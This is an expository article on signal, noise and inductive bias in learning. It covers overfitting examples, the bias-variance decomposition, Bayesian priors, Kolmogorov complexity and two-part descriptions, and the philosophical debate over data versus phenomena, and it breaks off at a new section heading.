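# How learning systems tell signal from noise, and whether data alone can settle it

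## What signal, noise and inductive bias mean

In statistics and machine learning, signal is the part of the data that a learner keeps as a pattern, and noise is whatever remains. A learner is anything that draws general conclusions from particular cases, such as a scientist fitting a curve to measurements, a child picking up a language, or a program that predicts the next word of a text. A learner has to separate signal from noise because new cases repeat only some features of the old ones. People disagree about what justifies drawing the line in one place rather than another, and the answer affects how much anyone should trust a scientific finding or a computer's forecast.

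Suppose a student hangs ten different weights from a spring, one at a time, and measures how far the spring stretches each time. On a graph, the ten points lie close to a straight line, but none lies exactly on it. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height at zero. A ninth-degree polynomial, which is a sum of powers of x up to x⁹, has ten, enough to fit a curve through all ten points exactly. Between the points, that curve rises and dips. The measurements can't settle which of these wiggles reflect the spring's behavior and which come from measurement error, because the polynomial fits the data exactly and the line also fits if small errors are allowed for. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several incompatible hypotheses and don't determine which is correct.

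Statisticians write the student's problem as

y = f(x) + e

where x is the weight, y the measured stretch, f the true relation between the two, and e everything that f leaves out. They usually assume that e averages zero, and they write σ² for its variance, the average of its square. The equation gives names to two parts of the data without separating them. Any curve at all can stand in for f, provided that e takes up the difference. If f is the ninth-degree polynomial, every e is zero; if f is the line, the ten values of e are the distances by which it misses.

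### Four things called noise

People put at least four different things into e. One is measurement error, as when the student reads the ruler at a slight angle. A better instrument would reduce this error.

Noise can also come from true randomness. Bishop and Bishop's textbook *Deep Learning* (2024) gives radioactive decay as its example of a process that is random in itself, and adds that noise more typically comes from sources of variation that nobody has observed. Observing those sources can in principle remove the noise they cause. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the randomness of decay is irreducible by physical law, and no richer set of hypotheses would make decay predictable.

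Noise can also mean variation that is irrelevant to the question. If the room warms during the afternoon and makes the spring stretch a little further, the extra stretch has a cause, but a student measuring the spring's stiffness will treat it as noise and average it away. For a student studying how metals respond to heat, the extra stretch is the signal and the effect of the weights is noise.

Finally, some variation is unpredictable because the learner lacks information, computing time or a rich enough set of hypotheses. Most models treat a coin toss as random, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in the Caltech lecture *Overfitting*, uses "deterministic noise" for the part of f that even the best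 available hypothesis cannot capture. In one demonstration, the data came from a 50th-degree polynomial with no random error added, so the only noise was structure that the fitted polynomials could not represent. A second-degree fit had an error of 0.029 on the points used for fitting and 0.120 on new points. A tenth-degree fit reduced the error on the fitted points to 0.00001, but its error on new points was 7,680.

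Researchers who study uncertainty call it aleatoric when they treat it as irreducible and epistemic when more knowledge would remove it, but they disagree about where to draw the line. *Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, describes two schools. One counts as aleatoric everything that the best hypothesis in a chosen set leaves unexplained. The other counts only what no hypothesis could predict because the inputs lack the necessary information. Suppose the student's spring stiffens slightly under heavy loads, but the student considers only straight lines. The first school would call the slight curvature irreducible noise, and the second would call it a correctable mistake. The disagreement is partly about words, but a student who considers the curvature irreducible has little reason to look for a better model.

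### Fitting too little and fitting too much

A learner's training data are the examples it learns from. Its test data are other examples from the same source, held back to measure how well it predicts. Its model class is the set of hypotheses it can choose from, such as all straight lines or all ninth-degree polynomials.

Bishop and Bishop work through a ten-point example in which, unlike the student, they know the true curve. They took ten evenly spaced values of x between 0 and 1, computed sin(2πx) at each, and added a little random noise. They then fitted polynomials of several degrees by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. A constant and a straight line fitted badly because neither can bend with the wave. This failure to capture real signal is called underfitting. A third-degree polynomial came close to the true wave. The ninth-degree polynomial went through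 all ten points but swung wildly between them. On 100 test points, its error was very large, while degrees three to eight all did well. The ninth-degree polynomial was overfitting, which means it fitted accidents of the training data and so predicted new data worse.

The ninth-degree class contains every third-degree polynomial, including the good curve, but least squares gave a curve that also matched the ten errors. The largest coefficient in the third-degree fit is about 34 in absolute value. In the ninth-degree fit it is about 372,000, because the fit uses huge positive and negative terms that balance each other only at the ten points.

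If the true relation for the student's spring is a straight line, we can calculate the expected error of each fit in advance. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) gives the expected squared error of a least-squares fit with d + 1 adjustable numbers and N points as σ²(1 − (d + 1)/N) on the training data and σ²(1 + (d + 1)/N) on fresh measurements at the same values of x. With ten points, the line's expected error is 0.8σ² on the old measurements and 1.2σ² on the new ones. For the ninth-degree polynomial, the expected errors are zero and 2σ², because it reproduces every error in the old measurements and the new ones have different errors. The generalization gap, which is the difference between the expected errors on new and old measurements, is 0.4σ² for the line and 2σ² for the polynomial. The polynomial's error may be much larger at weights between the original ten.

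A standard result, the bias-variance decomposition, separates the causes of error on new data. Let h(x) be the learner's prediction at x after training on one data set, and let m(x) be the average of such predictions over many data sets of the same size from the same source. Then

E[(y − h(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − m(x))² + E[(h(x) − m(x))²]

where E stands for an average over data sets and over new measurements at x. The first term on the right is the noise. The second is the squared bias, the amount by which the learner's typical prediction misses the truth. The third is the variance, the amount by which its predictions jump about from one data set to the next. To derive the formula, write y − h as (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − h) and square it. The three squares are the three terms. The cross products average to zero, because the error in a new measurement averages zero whatever the training data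 were, and because m − h averages zero by the definition of m.

In Abu-Mostafa's numerical example, the true function is sin(πx) for x between −1 and 1, and the data contain no random error. Two learners each get only two points, and one fits a constant while the other fits a straight line.

| Model class | Error of the best member | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
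| Constants | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Straight lines | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.69 | 1.90 |

The first learner chooses the mean of two heights as its constant. Over many data sets these means average zero, so the squared bias is the average of sin²(πx), which is one half. Each height has a variance of one half, so the mean of two has a variance of one quarter. The line does worse because two points that lie close together can tilt it to almost any angle. The best line approximates the wave much better than the best constant does, but a learner with two points is unlikely to find it. Abu-Mostafa advises matching the complexity of the model to the available data rather than to the complexity of the truth.

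How much of the variation in its data a learner can safely treat as signal depends partly on how much data it has. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths drew 100 samples of ten points from a noisy quadratic curve and fitted lines, quadratics and eighth-degree polynomials to each. The lines had high bias, the eighth-degree polynomials had enormous variance, and the quadratics had little of either. With 100 points in each sample, the eighth-degree fits varied barely more than the quadratic ones.

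The usual picture is a U-shaped curve in which test error falls and then rises as models become more flexible. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains where this picture fails. Test error peaks at about the point where a model has just enough flexibility to interpolate, meaning to fit every training example exactly. It can fall again when the adjustable numbers far outnumber the examples, a pattern known as double descent. A ninth-degree polynomial fitted to ten points sits at the peak. A much larger model can fit the same points exactly in infinitely many ways, some of them nearly smooth, and its test error depends on which of these fits training produces.

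### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one pattern to another when both fit the data equally well. It is largely unrelated to the statistical bias in the decomposition above, which, as Griffiths notes, depends on the true function f. A learner that fits only straight lines has no statistical bias if f is a line and a good deal if f is a wave, but its inductive bias is the same in both cases.

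The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in the textbook *Machine Learning*, gave a definition that later authors still use: a learner's inductive bias is the smallest set of assumptions that would turn its predictions into logical deductions. Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025), in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, write it as

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, D)

where D is the training data, x a new case, A(x, D) the prediction of the learning method A, and B the bias. The sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. *Inductive Bias*, a blog essay, illustrates the idea with swans. Someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that the next will be white has not reasoned deductively, but the prediction becomes a deduction once the premise "all swans are the same color" is added. For the spring, if the measurements had no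 error, the premise "f is a straight line" would do, since two points then fix every other value. With noisy measurements the student needs a further premise, that the right line is the one with the smallest sum of squared misses. Mitchell's definition does not require the learner to hold these premises consciously, or at all. They are what an observer would have to add to make the learner's conclusions follow.

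An inductive bias can be a restriction on the model class or a preference within it. A learner restricted to straight lines will never produce a curve, however much data it sees. A learner with a preference might allow polynomials up to the ninth degree but penalize higher powers more heavily. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and gives a formula for it. The learner minimizes its misfit to the data plus a penalty, the sum of γʲwⱼ² over all powers j, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number greater than 1. A coefficient on x⁹ adds far more to the penalty than an equal coefficient on x, so the learner uses high powers only where they improve the fit enough to offset the penalty.

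Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, a plain 15th-degree polynomial and a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty on three problems of differing complexity. The penalized version did at least as well as the others at every training set size, and Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. But a preference, like a restriction, has to suit the problem. When Bishop and Bishop penalized large coefficients in their ninth-degree fit, a light penalty brought the curve close to the true wave, but a heavy one made it miss the wave altogether.

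### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is an inductive bias stated as probabilities given to hypotheses before the data are seen. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

Here p(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, p(d | h) is the probability of the data d if h is true, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration. The posterior probability, p(h | d), is the credence we should give h after seeing the data. Suppose the student gives a straight line a prior of 0.9 and a particular curve a prior of 0.1, and the data are five times as probable under the curve. The posterior for the curve is (5 × 0.1)/(5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 0.36, so the line is still more probable even though the curve fits the data better.

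Both kinds of inductive bias, restrictions and preferences, can be expressed as prior probabilities. A restriction gives probability zero to everything outside the model class. To express a preference, Griffiths uses a bell-shaped prior on each coefficient of a polynomial, with a narrower prior for each higher power of x. Strongly curved functions therefore start out improbable, but enough data can still make them probable.

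People with different priors can draw opposite lessons from the same data. *Inductive Bias* gives the example of an urn holding ten balls, from which the first three drawn, without replacement, are all red. Someone who knew that the urn started with five red and five white balls will put the chance of another red at 2/7. Someone who thought the urn had been filled using a single unknown rate of red, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, will put it at 4/5. Someone who was sure that each ball had an independent one-in-four chance of being red will still say 1/4, because on that assumption the run of reds is noise and gives no information about the remaining balls.

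### Five views and three disputes

Theorists have given five main answers to the question of what separates signal from noise. The first is that the distinction lies in the data themselves. Signal is the regularity that allows a shorter description of the data, and Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that outputs them. The second is that the distinction depends on the investigator's purpose, so the warming of the spring is noise in one inquiry and the finding in another. The third is that it depends on prior assumptions, because data without them leave every unseen case open, a point that the no-free-lunch theorems make precise. The fourth is that it depends on tests, so a fluctuation counts as signal if chance alone would rarely have produced it or if it appears again in new data. The fifth is that it depends on the learner's computing power, so any structure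 that the learner cannot extract with the time and memory it has counts as noise.

These views conflict on three factual questions. The first is whether a preference for simplicity explains why neural networks succeed. These are programs with up to billions of adjustable numbers, and they often predict well even after fitting their training data exactly. The second is whether different learners find the same signal when trained separately. The third is whether analysts given the same data, or annotators given the same examples to label, agree on what is noise.

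## The view that the division lies in the data themselves

If the division between signal and noise lies in the data themselves, patterned data must have some property that patternless data lack, regardless of who examines them. The leading candidate is compressibility. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a philosophy paper about whether beliefs exist, uses it to define when a pattern is real.

Dennett's main example was a set of six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and then adding random errors. In one picture the bars are almost perfect, and in another there are so many errors that nobody could see any bars. The simplest way to send someone a picture is as a bit map, which gives the color of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. A nearly perfect picture takes fewer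 bits to send as a description of the bars and a list of the exceptions. Giving the number of a dot takes ten bits, so nine wrong dots add only 90 bits.

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing all 225 exceptions this way takes 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A shorter code is possible if the sender and the friend agree on a numbered list of all the ways to place 225 errors among 900 dots. The sender can then give the position of the actual pattern in that list, which takes only about 725 bits. When half the dots are wrong, even this method saves nothing.

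For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the observer. If someone printed the same 900 bits as a row of hexadecimal digits, people would see no bars, but the short description would still exist. The criterion also allows for degrees. The website Geometry Matters reproduces six 65-kilobyte checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse with increasing amounts of noise. They compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

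Many different patterns can pass Dennett's test in the same data. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a stricter one, and McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes the definition they gave in 2007. It has two conditions. The pattern must be projectible, which means that it supports predictions about cases nobody has observed. It must also have a model whose encoding has less "logical depth" than a bit map, and no physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of even lower depth. Logical depth is strictly a measure of computing time, but McAllister reads the condition as a demand for economy: a pattern is real only if no more economical pattern does its work. (McAllister rejects both definitions, arguing that neither successful prediction nor economy of description can separate patterns that correspond to structures in the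 world from patterns that do not.)

Ladyman later added, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, that real objects show up in more than one kind of data. Some physicists doubted that atoms existed until several unrelated methods gave matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Dennett's dots can't be cross-checked this way because they provide only one kind of data.

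### The length of the shortest description

Dennett's criterion compares lengths, and the length of a description depends on the language. In 1965 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed using computer programs as the descriptions. Ray Solomonoff had reached the same idea a few years earlier while working on a theory of prediction. A universal computer is one that can imitate any other computer when it receives a description of that computer as part of its input. Fix one such computer, U, and write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

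K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

or, in words, the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop.

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At most about one string in a thousand has a program ten bits shorter than the string.

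The choice of U matters less than one might expect. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses a translator program that lets U imitate V. The translator followed by V's shortest program for x is a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator, which doesn't depend on x. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey, adds that programs are essentially the only reasonable choice of description if the Church–Turing thesis is right, that is, if universal computers can carry out every mechanical procedure.

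Aaronson's blog post *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that K gives a clear, observer-independent meaning to the idea that a string has no patterns. A reader had asked whether the complexity of Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from chaos theory, fell when mathematicians learned to calculate them with a short program. Aaronson replied that it had been low all along, just as a composite number is composite before anyone writes it down. No program can compute K for every string, but any file-compression program gives an upper limit on K, and biologists can use such limits to measure how similar two DNA sequences are.

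The theorem, however, sets no upper limit on c. One commenter on Aaronson's post imagined a programming language with a built-in command for printing Feigenbaum's constants, and Aaronson accepted that dependence on the choice of computer was a legitimate criticism. For any single string, an engineer could design a universal computer that prints it from a one-bit program. Dennett considered a similar trick, naming the six pictures A to F and sending only a letter. He answered that a naming system has to be general, and names for every possible 900-dot picture would take up to 900 bits each. For short strings, the choice of computer can therefore outweigh everything else. It matters less as the data grow, because c stays the same.

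### Splitting the description into model and remainder

K(x) alone does not separate signal from noise. A million coin tosses have a higher complexity than a million bits of a novel, although they contain nothing for a learner to find. In talks in 1973 and 1974, Kolmogorov suggested a way to divide the total, using what is now known as a two-part description. First choose a finite set S of strings that includes x. This set is the model, and it expresses what x has in common with the other members. Then identify x by its position in a numbered list of the members. The full cost is

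K(S) + log₂|S|

where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set and |S| is the number of strings in it. The total can't be much below K(x), because the two parts together amount to a program for x.

Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, explain the method with a biased coin. Take a string of a million bits in which 100,000 are ones, scattered at random. A natural model is the set of all million-bit strings with exactly 100,000 ones. To specify this set, we have to give the number of ones, which lies between zero and a million. That takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. (This leaves out a short decoding program of fixed length and takes the length of the string as known.) The cost of picking out x from the set is close to nH(p), where n is the length of the string, p is the proportion of ones, and

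H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.1, the two terms are 0.332 and 0.137, so H(p) is 0.469 and the remainder takes about 469,000 bits. Other models divide the same string differently:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit strings | almost 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Strings with 100,000 ones | 20 | 469,000 | 469,000 |
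| Strings with 100,000 ones and the same first half as x | 234,500 | 234,500 | 469,000 |
| x alone | 469,000 | 0 | 469,000 |

The set of all million-bit strings does not reflect the shortage of ones, and its total is more than twice as long as necessary. The other three models have nearly the same total. Kolmogorov's approach is to choose the smallest model among those whose total is as short as possible, which here is the 20-bit one.

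Vitányi explains in *Meaningful Information* that a feature of the data belongs in the model only if it shortens the remainder by more than it lengthens the model. Stating the number of ones adds 20 bits to the model and removes 531,000 from the remainder, so the proportion of ones is signal. Copying out the first half of x adds 234,500 bits and removes the same number, so the positions of those ones are noise. If the ones had instead fallen on every tenth place, a rule for their positions would have added a few bits and removed all 469,000, so their positions would have been signal too.

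Kolmogorov's structure function records the best remainder available at each size of model:

h(k) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ k }

For the biased string, h(k) begins at about a million and drops to 469,000 when k reaches about 20. It then falls by one bit for every bit added to k, until it reaches zero. The model at the corner of this curve is the minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest set whose total is within a small constant of K(x). It is sufficient because it captures all the regularity in x, so x is a typical member of the set.

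In 1988 Moshe Koppel introduced a closely related measure called sophistication, in which the model is a program P and the remainder is its input D:

soph(x) = min { |P| : P(D) = x for some D, and |P| + |D| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here c is a small allowance, and P has to be total, meaning it halts on every input. A string of a million zeros and a string of a million coin tosses both have low sophistication. For a long record of the planets' positions, Vitányi would put the law of gravity and the observational settings in P and the measurement errors in D. He also proves that some strings have almost no noise part, and the simplest explanation of such a string is the string itself.

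Vereshchagin and Vitányi make the most ambitious claim for this approach in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. They measure how badly a model S fits data x by log₂|S| − K(x | S), where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that computes x when given S. This is close to zero when x is a typical member of S. They prove that, for any limit on the size of the model, the shortest two-part description always picks out a best-fitting model, whereas ordinary statistical methods do so only with high probability. The result holds even if the true source of the data is not among the models. In their example, 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up zero, and the fair coin is a bad model of these data even though it is their true source. On this account, separating signal from noise requires no assumptions about chance or about where the data came from.

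### A stable total and an unstable split

K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, can be treated as a property of the data because of the invariance theorem, which shows that changing the universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that the theorem limits only the change in total length, and that the split between model and remainder can change by any amount.

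*The problem of Sophistication*, a talk on the same work, starts with the simplest way of measuring the model. The shortest program for x begins with a code that specifies which machine the universal computer should imitate, and the rest is input for that machine. Some theorists measure the amount of structure in x by the length of this opening code. An earlier paper by Adriaans, *Facticity as the amount of self-descriptive information in a data set* (2012), takes this approach.

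A universal computer need not use efficient codes, however. Bloem and colleagues describe a computer V that identifies each machine by a run of zeros whose length grows in proportion to the machine's number in a standard list. A machine that normally takes 400 bits to describe can have a number around 2⁴⁰⁰, and the observable universe could not store that many zeros. V is still a valid universal computer, and K hardly changes, because V can use a fixed number of extra bits to imitate an efficient universal computer and run the short program on that. But the "model" at the front of the program is then the efficient computer, whatever x is. If we forbid universal computers as models, the measured amount of structure depends heavily on how inefficient V's codes are.

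Most definitions of sophistication avoid this problem by measuring a model's size as its Kolmogorov complexity, K(S). A change of computer then alters the size of every model by at most a constant. But even a constant can change the result, because the definition admits only models whose total is within c bits of K(x). In the table above, three very different models have almost the same total. Suppose that c is 10 bits and that a new computer adds 50 bits to the code for every set except those with a single member. The 20-bit model no longer qualifies, but the set containing only x still does. The same string's sophistication therefore rises from 20 bits to about 469,000.

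Bloem and colleagues show that computers of this kind exist for any size of penalty, so a larger c would not help. They call this overfitting because the model includes every accidental detail of the data.

In their underfitting case, a universal computer can serve as the model, with the shortest program for x as the remainder. The model has a fixed size, and for every string the combined length of model and remainder is close to the minimum. On some computers this model is therefore always selected, and all the structure in x counts as noise. Koppel's rule that P must halt on every input excludes it, because a universal computer runs forever on some inputs.

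Bloem and colleagues get around the rule with a model that imitates a universal computer but stops after a number of steps set by the Ackermann function. This function grows so quickly that the limit would never interrupt a program anyone could wait for. The model always halts, and on some reference computers it is selected for almost every normal string. Only structure that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack would then count as signal, and the faces, landscapes and plot twists in a television broadcast would all belong to the remainder.

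These computers are contrived, but if a defender of the view insists on a natural one, the split is no longer a property of the data alone. It also depends on the choice of computer, which the invariance theorem was supposed to make unimportant. Bloem and colleagues conclude that it "may be impossible to objectively quantify the sophistication" of data, though they call their arguments for this general conclusion informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

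The main theorem in Semenov and colleagues' paper is a partial answer, although they do not frame it as a reply. Kolmogorov proposed three ways to study how the complexity of a string breaks down: limiting the time a program may take, limiting the size of the model, and asking how typical the string is of a simple set. Each gives a curve, and for a string of length n the three curves agree to within a multiple of log n.

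This suggests that the objective feature of the data is the whole curve rather than one number read from it. A computer that adds 50 bits to the code for most models badly distorts the sophistication of the biased string but barely changes its structure function. The sharp drop from a million to 469,000 is still visible, but it comes when k is about 70 instead of 20.

However, log₂ of a million is about 20, so the theorem's margin of error is at least as large as the whole model in this example. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) points to a related weakness. If the data depend on a continuous quantity, such as the bias of a coin, the model part keeps growing with the logarithm of the data's length. The same coin is no more complicated after a billion tosses, but stating the number of ones then takes 30 bits.

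### Why the curve is flat for ordinary data

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, raises a more serious problem, which affects the curve itself. It involves the halting sequence, an infinite string of bits that records, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. No computer can work out this sequence. Epstein measures how much information it has about x by

I(x ; H) = K(x) − K(x | H)

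where H is the halting sequence. This is the number of bits by which the shortest program for x would shrink if the computer could consult H. Using a theorem that Gács, Tromp and Vitányi published in 2001, Epstein shows that the minimal sufficient statistic of x has a complexity of at most about

K(K(x)) + I(x ; H)

give or take a logarithmic term. K(K(x)) is the cost of stating the number K(x), which is tiny compared with K(x) itself. If I(x ; H) is also small, a tiny model is enough to bring the total down to K(x), and larger models bring no further improvement. A graph of k + h(k) − K(x), the excess of the best total over the minimum, is then flat almost from the start.

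The proof builds a model that suits nearly every string. Suppose K(x) is k, and all programs of up to k bits are run side by side, with the strings they produce listed in order of appearance. Written in binary and compared from the left, x's position in the list and the list's final length first differ at some digit. The model is the block of strings whose positions match x's up to and including that digit. The list always runs past the end of this block, so a program given k and those opening digits can print the whole block. Describing the block and then x's place in it takes close to K(x) bits in total. Only a few opening digits are needed unless x appears near the very end of the list, and strings that appear there share a lot of information with the halting sequence.

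This block is a terrible model by ordinary standards. Its members may have nothing in common except that their complexity is at most k and that they appear at about the same stage. Yet describing it takes about as few bits as describing a sensible model. For the biased string, K(x) is around 469,000, a number that takes 19 bits to state, while the number of ones takes 20. The theory therefore gives no grounds, to within a logarithmic margin, for choosing the set of strings with 100,000 ones over this arbitrary block.

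Epstein also argues that all real data are like this. The argument relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, which implies that strings sharing a lot of information with the halting sequence cannot be found in the physical world. The postulate could be wrong, but a proven result supports the same conclusion. If a computer program can simulate the source of some data, the chance that the data share m bits more information with the halting sequence than the program does is at most about 2⁻ᵐ.

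*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Mathematicians have proved that highly sophisticated strings exist but cannot identify one, and many objects that seem complex are no longer so when programs have unlimited time to run. The paper's measure, epiplexity, therefore limits how long programs can run.

Epstein compares the theory with astrology, which rules nothing out. If every finite set is allowed as a model, some small model will suit any ordinary string, so no data could count against the theory. A narrower class of models can fail, such as Markov chains, in which the probability of each bit depends only on the few bits before it. Some strings look like coin tosses although a short program generates them, and a Markov chain's total for such a string stays well above K(x). An investigator can learn from that failure that the chain has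 missed some structure.

### How much of the division is objective

The objections do not change the total. If someone finds a description of a million-bit string that is 500,000 bits shorter than the string, the string has a pattern, and it will still have one on any other computer with a reasonably short translator. But nobody can compute K, so nobody can prove that a long record of coin tosses has no short description. Semenov and colleagues point out that finding a single short description of the record would still refute the claim that the coin was fair.

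Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for a high rate of errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown's pattern is more complicated and makes fewer errors. Both get rich. Brown says that Jones's noise is really pattern, and Jones replies that the simpler system is less work and allows more bets. Dennett accepts that two patterns can be equally real even when the people using them disagree about which parts of the world are noise, and that no deeper fact need settle their disagreement. On this view, each pattern exists objectively, but the line between pattern and noise is partly up to the observer.

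Ladyman and Ross tried to close this gap by requiring that no other pattern describe the same data more economically. That may settle cases in which one pattern is far more economical than its rivals, but in close cases the choice of computer can change which pattern counts as the most economical.

The remaining option is to restrict the models. In practice, statisticians who use two-part descriptions follow the minimum description length principle. They seek the shortest total description within a limited class of models, using codes that a computer can calculate. Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial limits on both the models and their codes. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) likewise defines the structure in a string relative to a stated class of models.

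The data determine the division once the class and code are fixed, but they don't determine the class. For the string with a one in every tenth place, an investigator whose models specify only the number of ones will find 20 bits of signal and 469,000 bits of noise. An investigator whose models include repeating patterns will find a short rule and almost no noise. K(x) favors the repeating pattern here because the totals differ so much. It doesn't single out a model when several have nearly the same total, as three did for the string with its ones scattered at random.

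## The view that the investigator's purpose draws the line

When several models describe the same data almost equally briefly, an investigator can choose among them according to what they want to know. Given the same measurements of a spring, a student measuring its stiffness and a student studying the effect of heat would each discard variation that the other keeps. Since the late 1980s, philosophers of science have argued about whether such choices are only a convenience or whether only a purpose separates a pattern from the rest of the data.

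### Data and phenomena

The argument began with a proposal that gives the investigator's purpose hardly any role. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) rejected the common view that scientific theories explain what people observe, and distinguished data from phenomena. Data are the records that observers and instruments produce, such as thermometer readings or photographs of particle tracks. Phenomena are what theories explain, and people usually can't observe them directly.

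Their main example was the melting point of lead, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel had treated as observable. To measure it, an experimenter can put powdered lead in a thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and take a reading when the tube changes color. The sensor is never at exactly the same temperature as the lead, and nobody can tell precisely when melting starts, so repeated readings of one sample differ slightly. Suppose the causes of these differences act independently, have roughly equal effects that add together, and are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. The readings will then follow a bell curve, and their mean will be a good estimate of the true melting point. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number. If 25 readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the standard error is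 0.1, and the experimenter might report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C even if none of the readings was 327.5.

A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why a particular reading was 327.8, because that also depends on the purity of the sample, how the thermometer works and how the experimenter read it. For Bogen and Woodward, who thought of phenomena "as belonging to the natural order itself", the melting point is therefore the signal and the scatter in the readings is noise, whatever anyone is interested in.

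*Data and Phenomena* (Woodward, 1989) describes how to recognize a phenomenon. It has stable features that recur in different situations, and different instruments can detect it. For example, two laboratories found evidence of weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles. One used photographs of tracks in liquid and the other used electronic detectors, so their data looked nothing alike. A real phenomenon should also become easier to detect as methods improve. If an alleged effect fades as experimenters tighten their controls, as in parapsychology, they have reason to suspect that it doesn't exist. Woodward compared the work to adjusting a faulty radio until a station comes through clearly.

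### Why someone has to choose a noise level

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, argued that this account contradicts itself. The argument starts from arithmetic. Any data set F is the sum of any pattern A and a remainder R:

F(x) = A(x) + R(x)

Whatever A is, subtracting it from F gives an R that makes the equation true. "Noise" here means only this difference, so even perfectly accurate measurements contain noise relative to most patterns. Suppose that four readings of lead's melting point are 327.4, 327.6, 327.3 and 327.7. Here are four of the infinitely many ways to divide them:

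| Pattern | Values of the pattern | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 327.5 | 327.5, 327.5, 327.5, 327.5 | −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 |
| Alternating | 327.35, 327.65, 327.35, 327.65 | 0.05, −0.05, −0.05, 0.05 |
| Constant at 300 | 300, 300, 300, 300 | 27.4, 27.6, 27.3, 27.7 |
| The readings themselves | 327.4, 327.6, 327.3, 327.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Bogen and Woodward believe that the world contains relatively few phenomena, so they have to explain how the patterns that correspond to phenomena differ from other patterns. They can't answer that scientific theories explain only the first kind, because they have already defined the job of theories as explaining phenomena, and the answer would be circular.

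Woodward's answer was that the right patterns are stable, fairly simple and general. McAllister objects that infinitely many patterns have each of these properties. A constant at 300, or at any other value, is as simple as a constant at 327.5. To narrow the set, Bogen and Woodward would also have to limit the amount of noise. If the limit is zero, only a pattern that matches every reading exactly qualifies, and they had already said that theories don't explain individual readings. Any other limit is a number that somebody has to choose, because one can describe the same data as containing any amount of noise. What counts as a phenomenon therefore depends on a stipulation, which Bogen and Woodward denied.

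McAllister instead treated "phenomenon" as a label that investigators give to the patterns they want to explain. One scientist may study the near-constancy of lead's melting point while another studies how it varies with air pressure or a magnetic field. Kepler took the planets' orbits to be ellipses, with a certain level of noise. Newton took them to be curves that depart slightly from ellipses because other bodies pull on the planets, and his curves fit the same data with less noise. On McAllister's account, neither found the one true phenomenon of planetary motion. Unlike a radio broadcast, a pattern in scientific data doesn't come labeled as the signal.

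The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't follow that all limits are equally good. Limits of 0.2 degrees and 1 degree both admit the constant at 327.5 and exclude the constant at 300. Both also admit the alternating pattern, which fits better than the constant at 327.5. Any reason to reject the pattern must come from something other than its fit to these four readings.

### From chosen patterns to real ones

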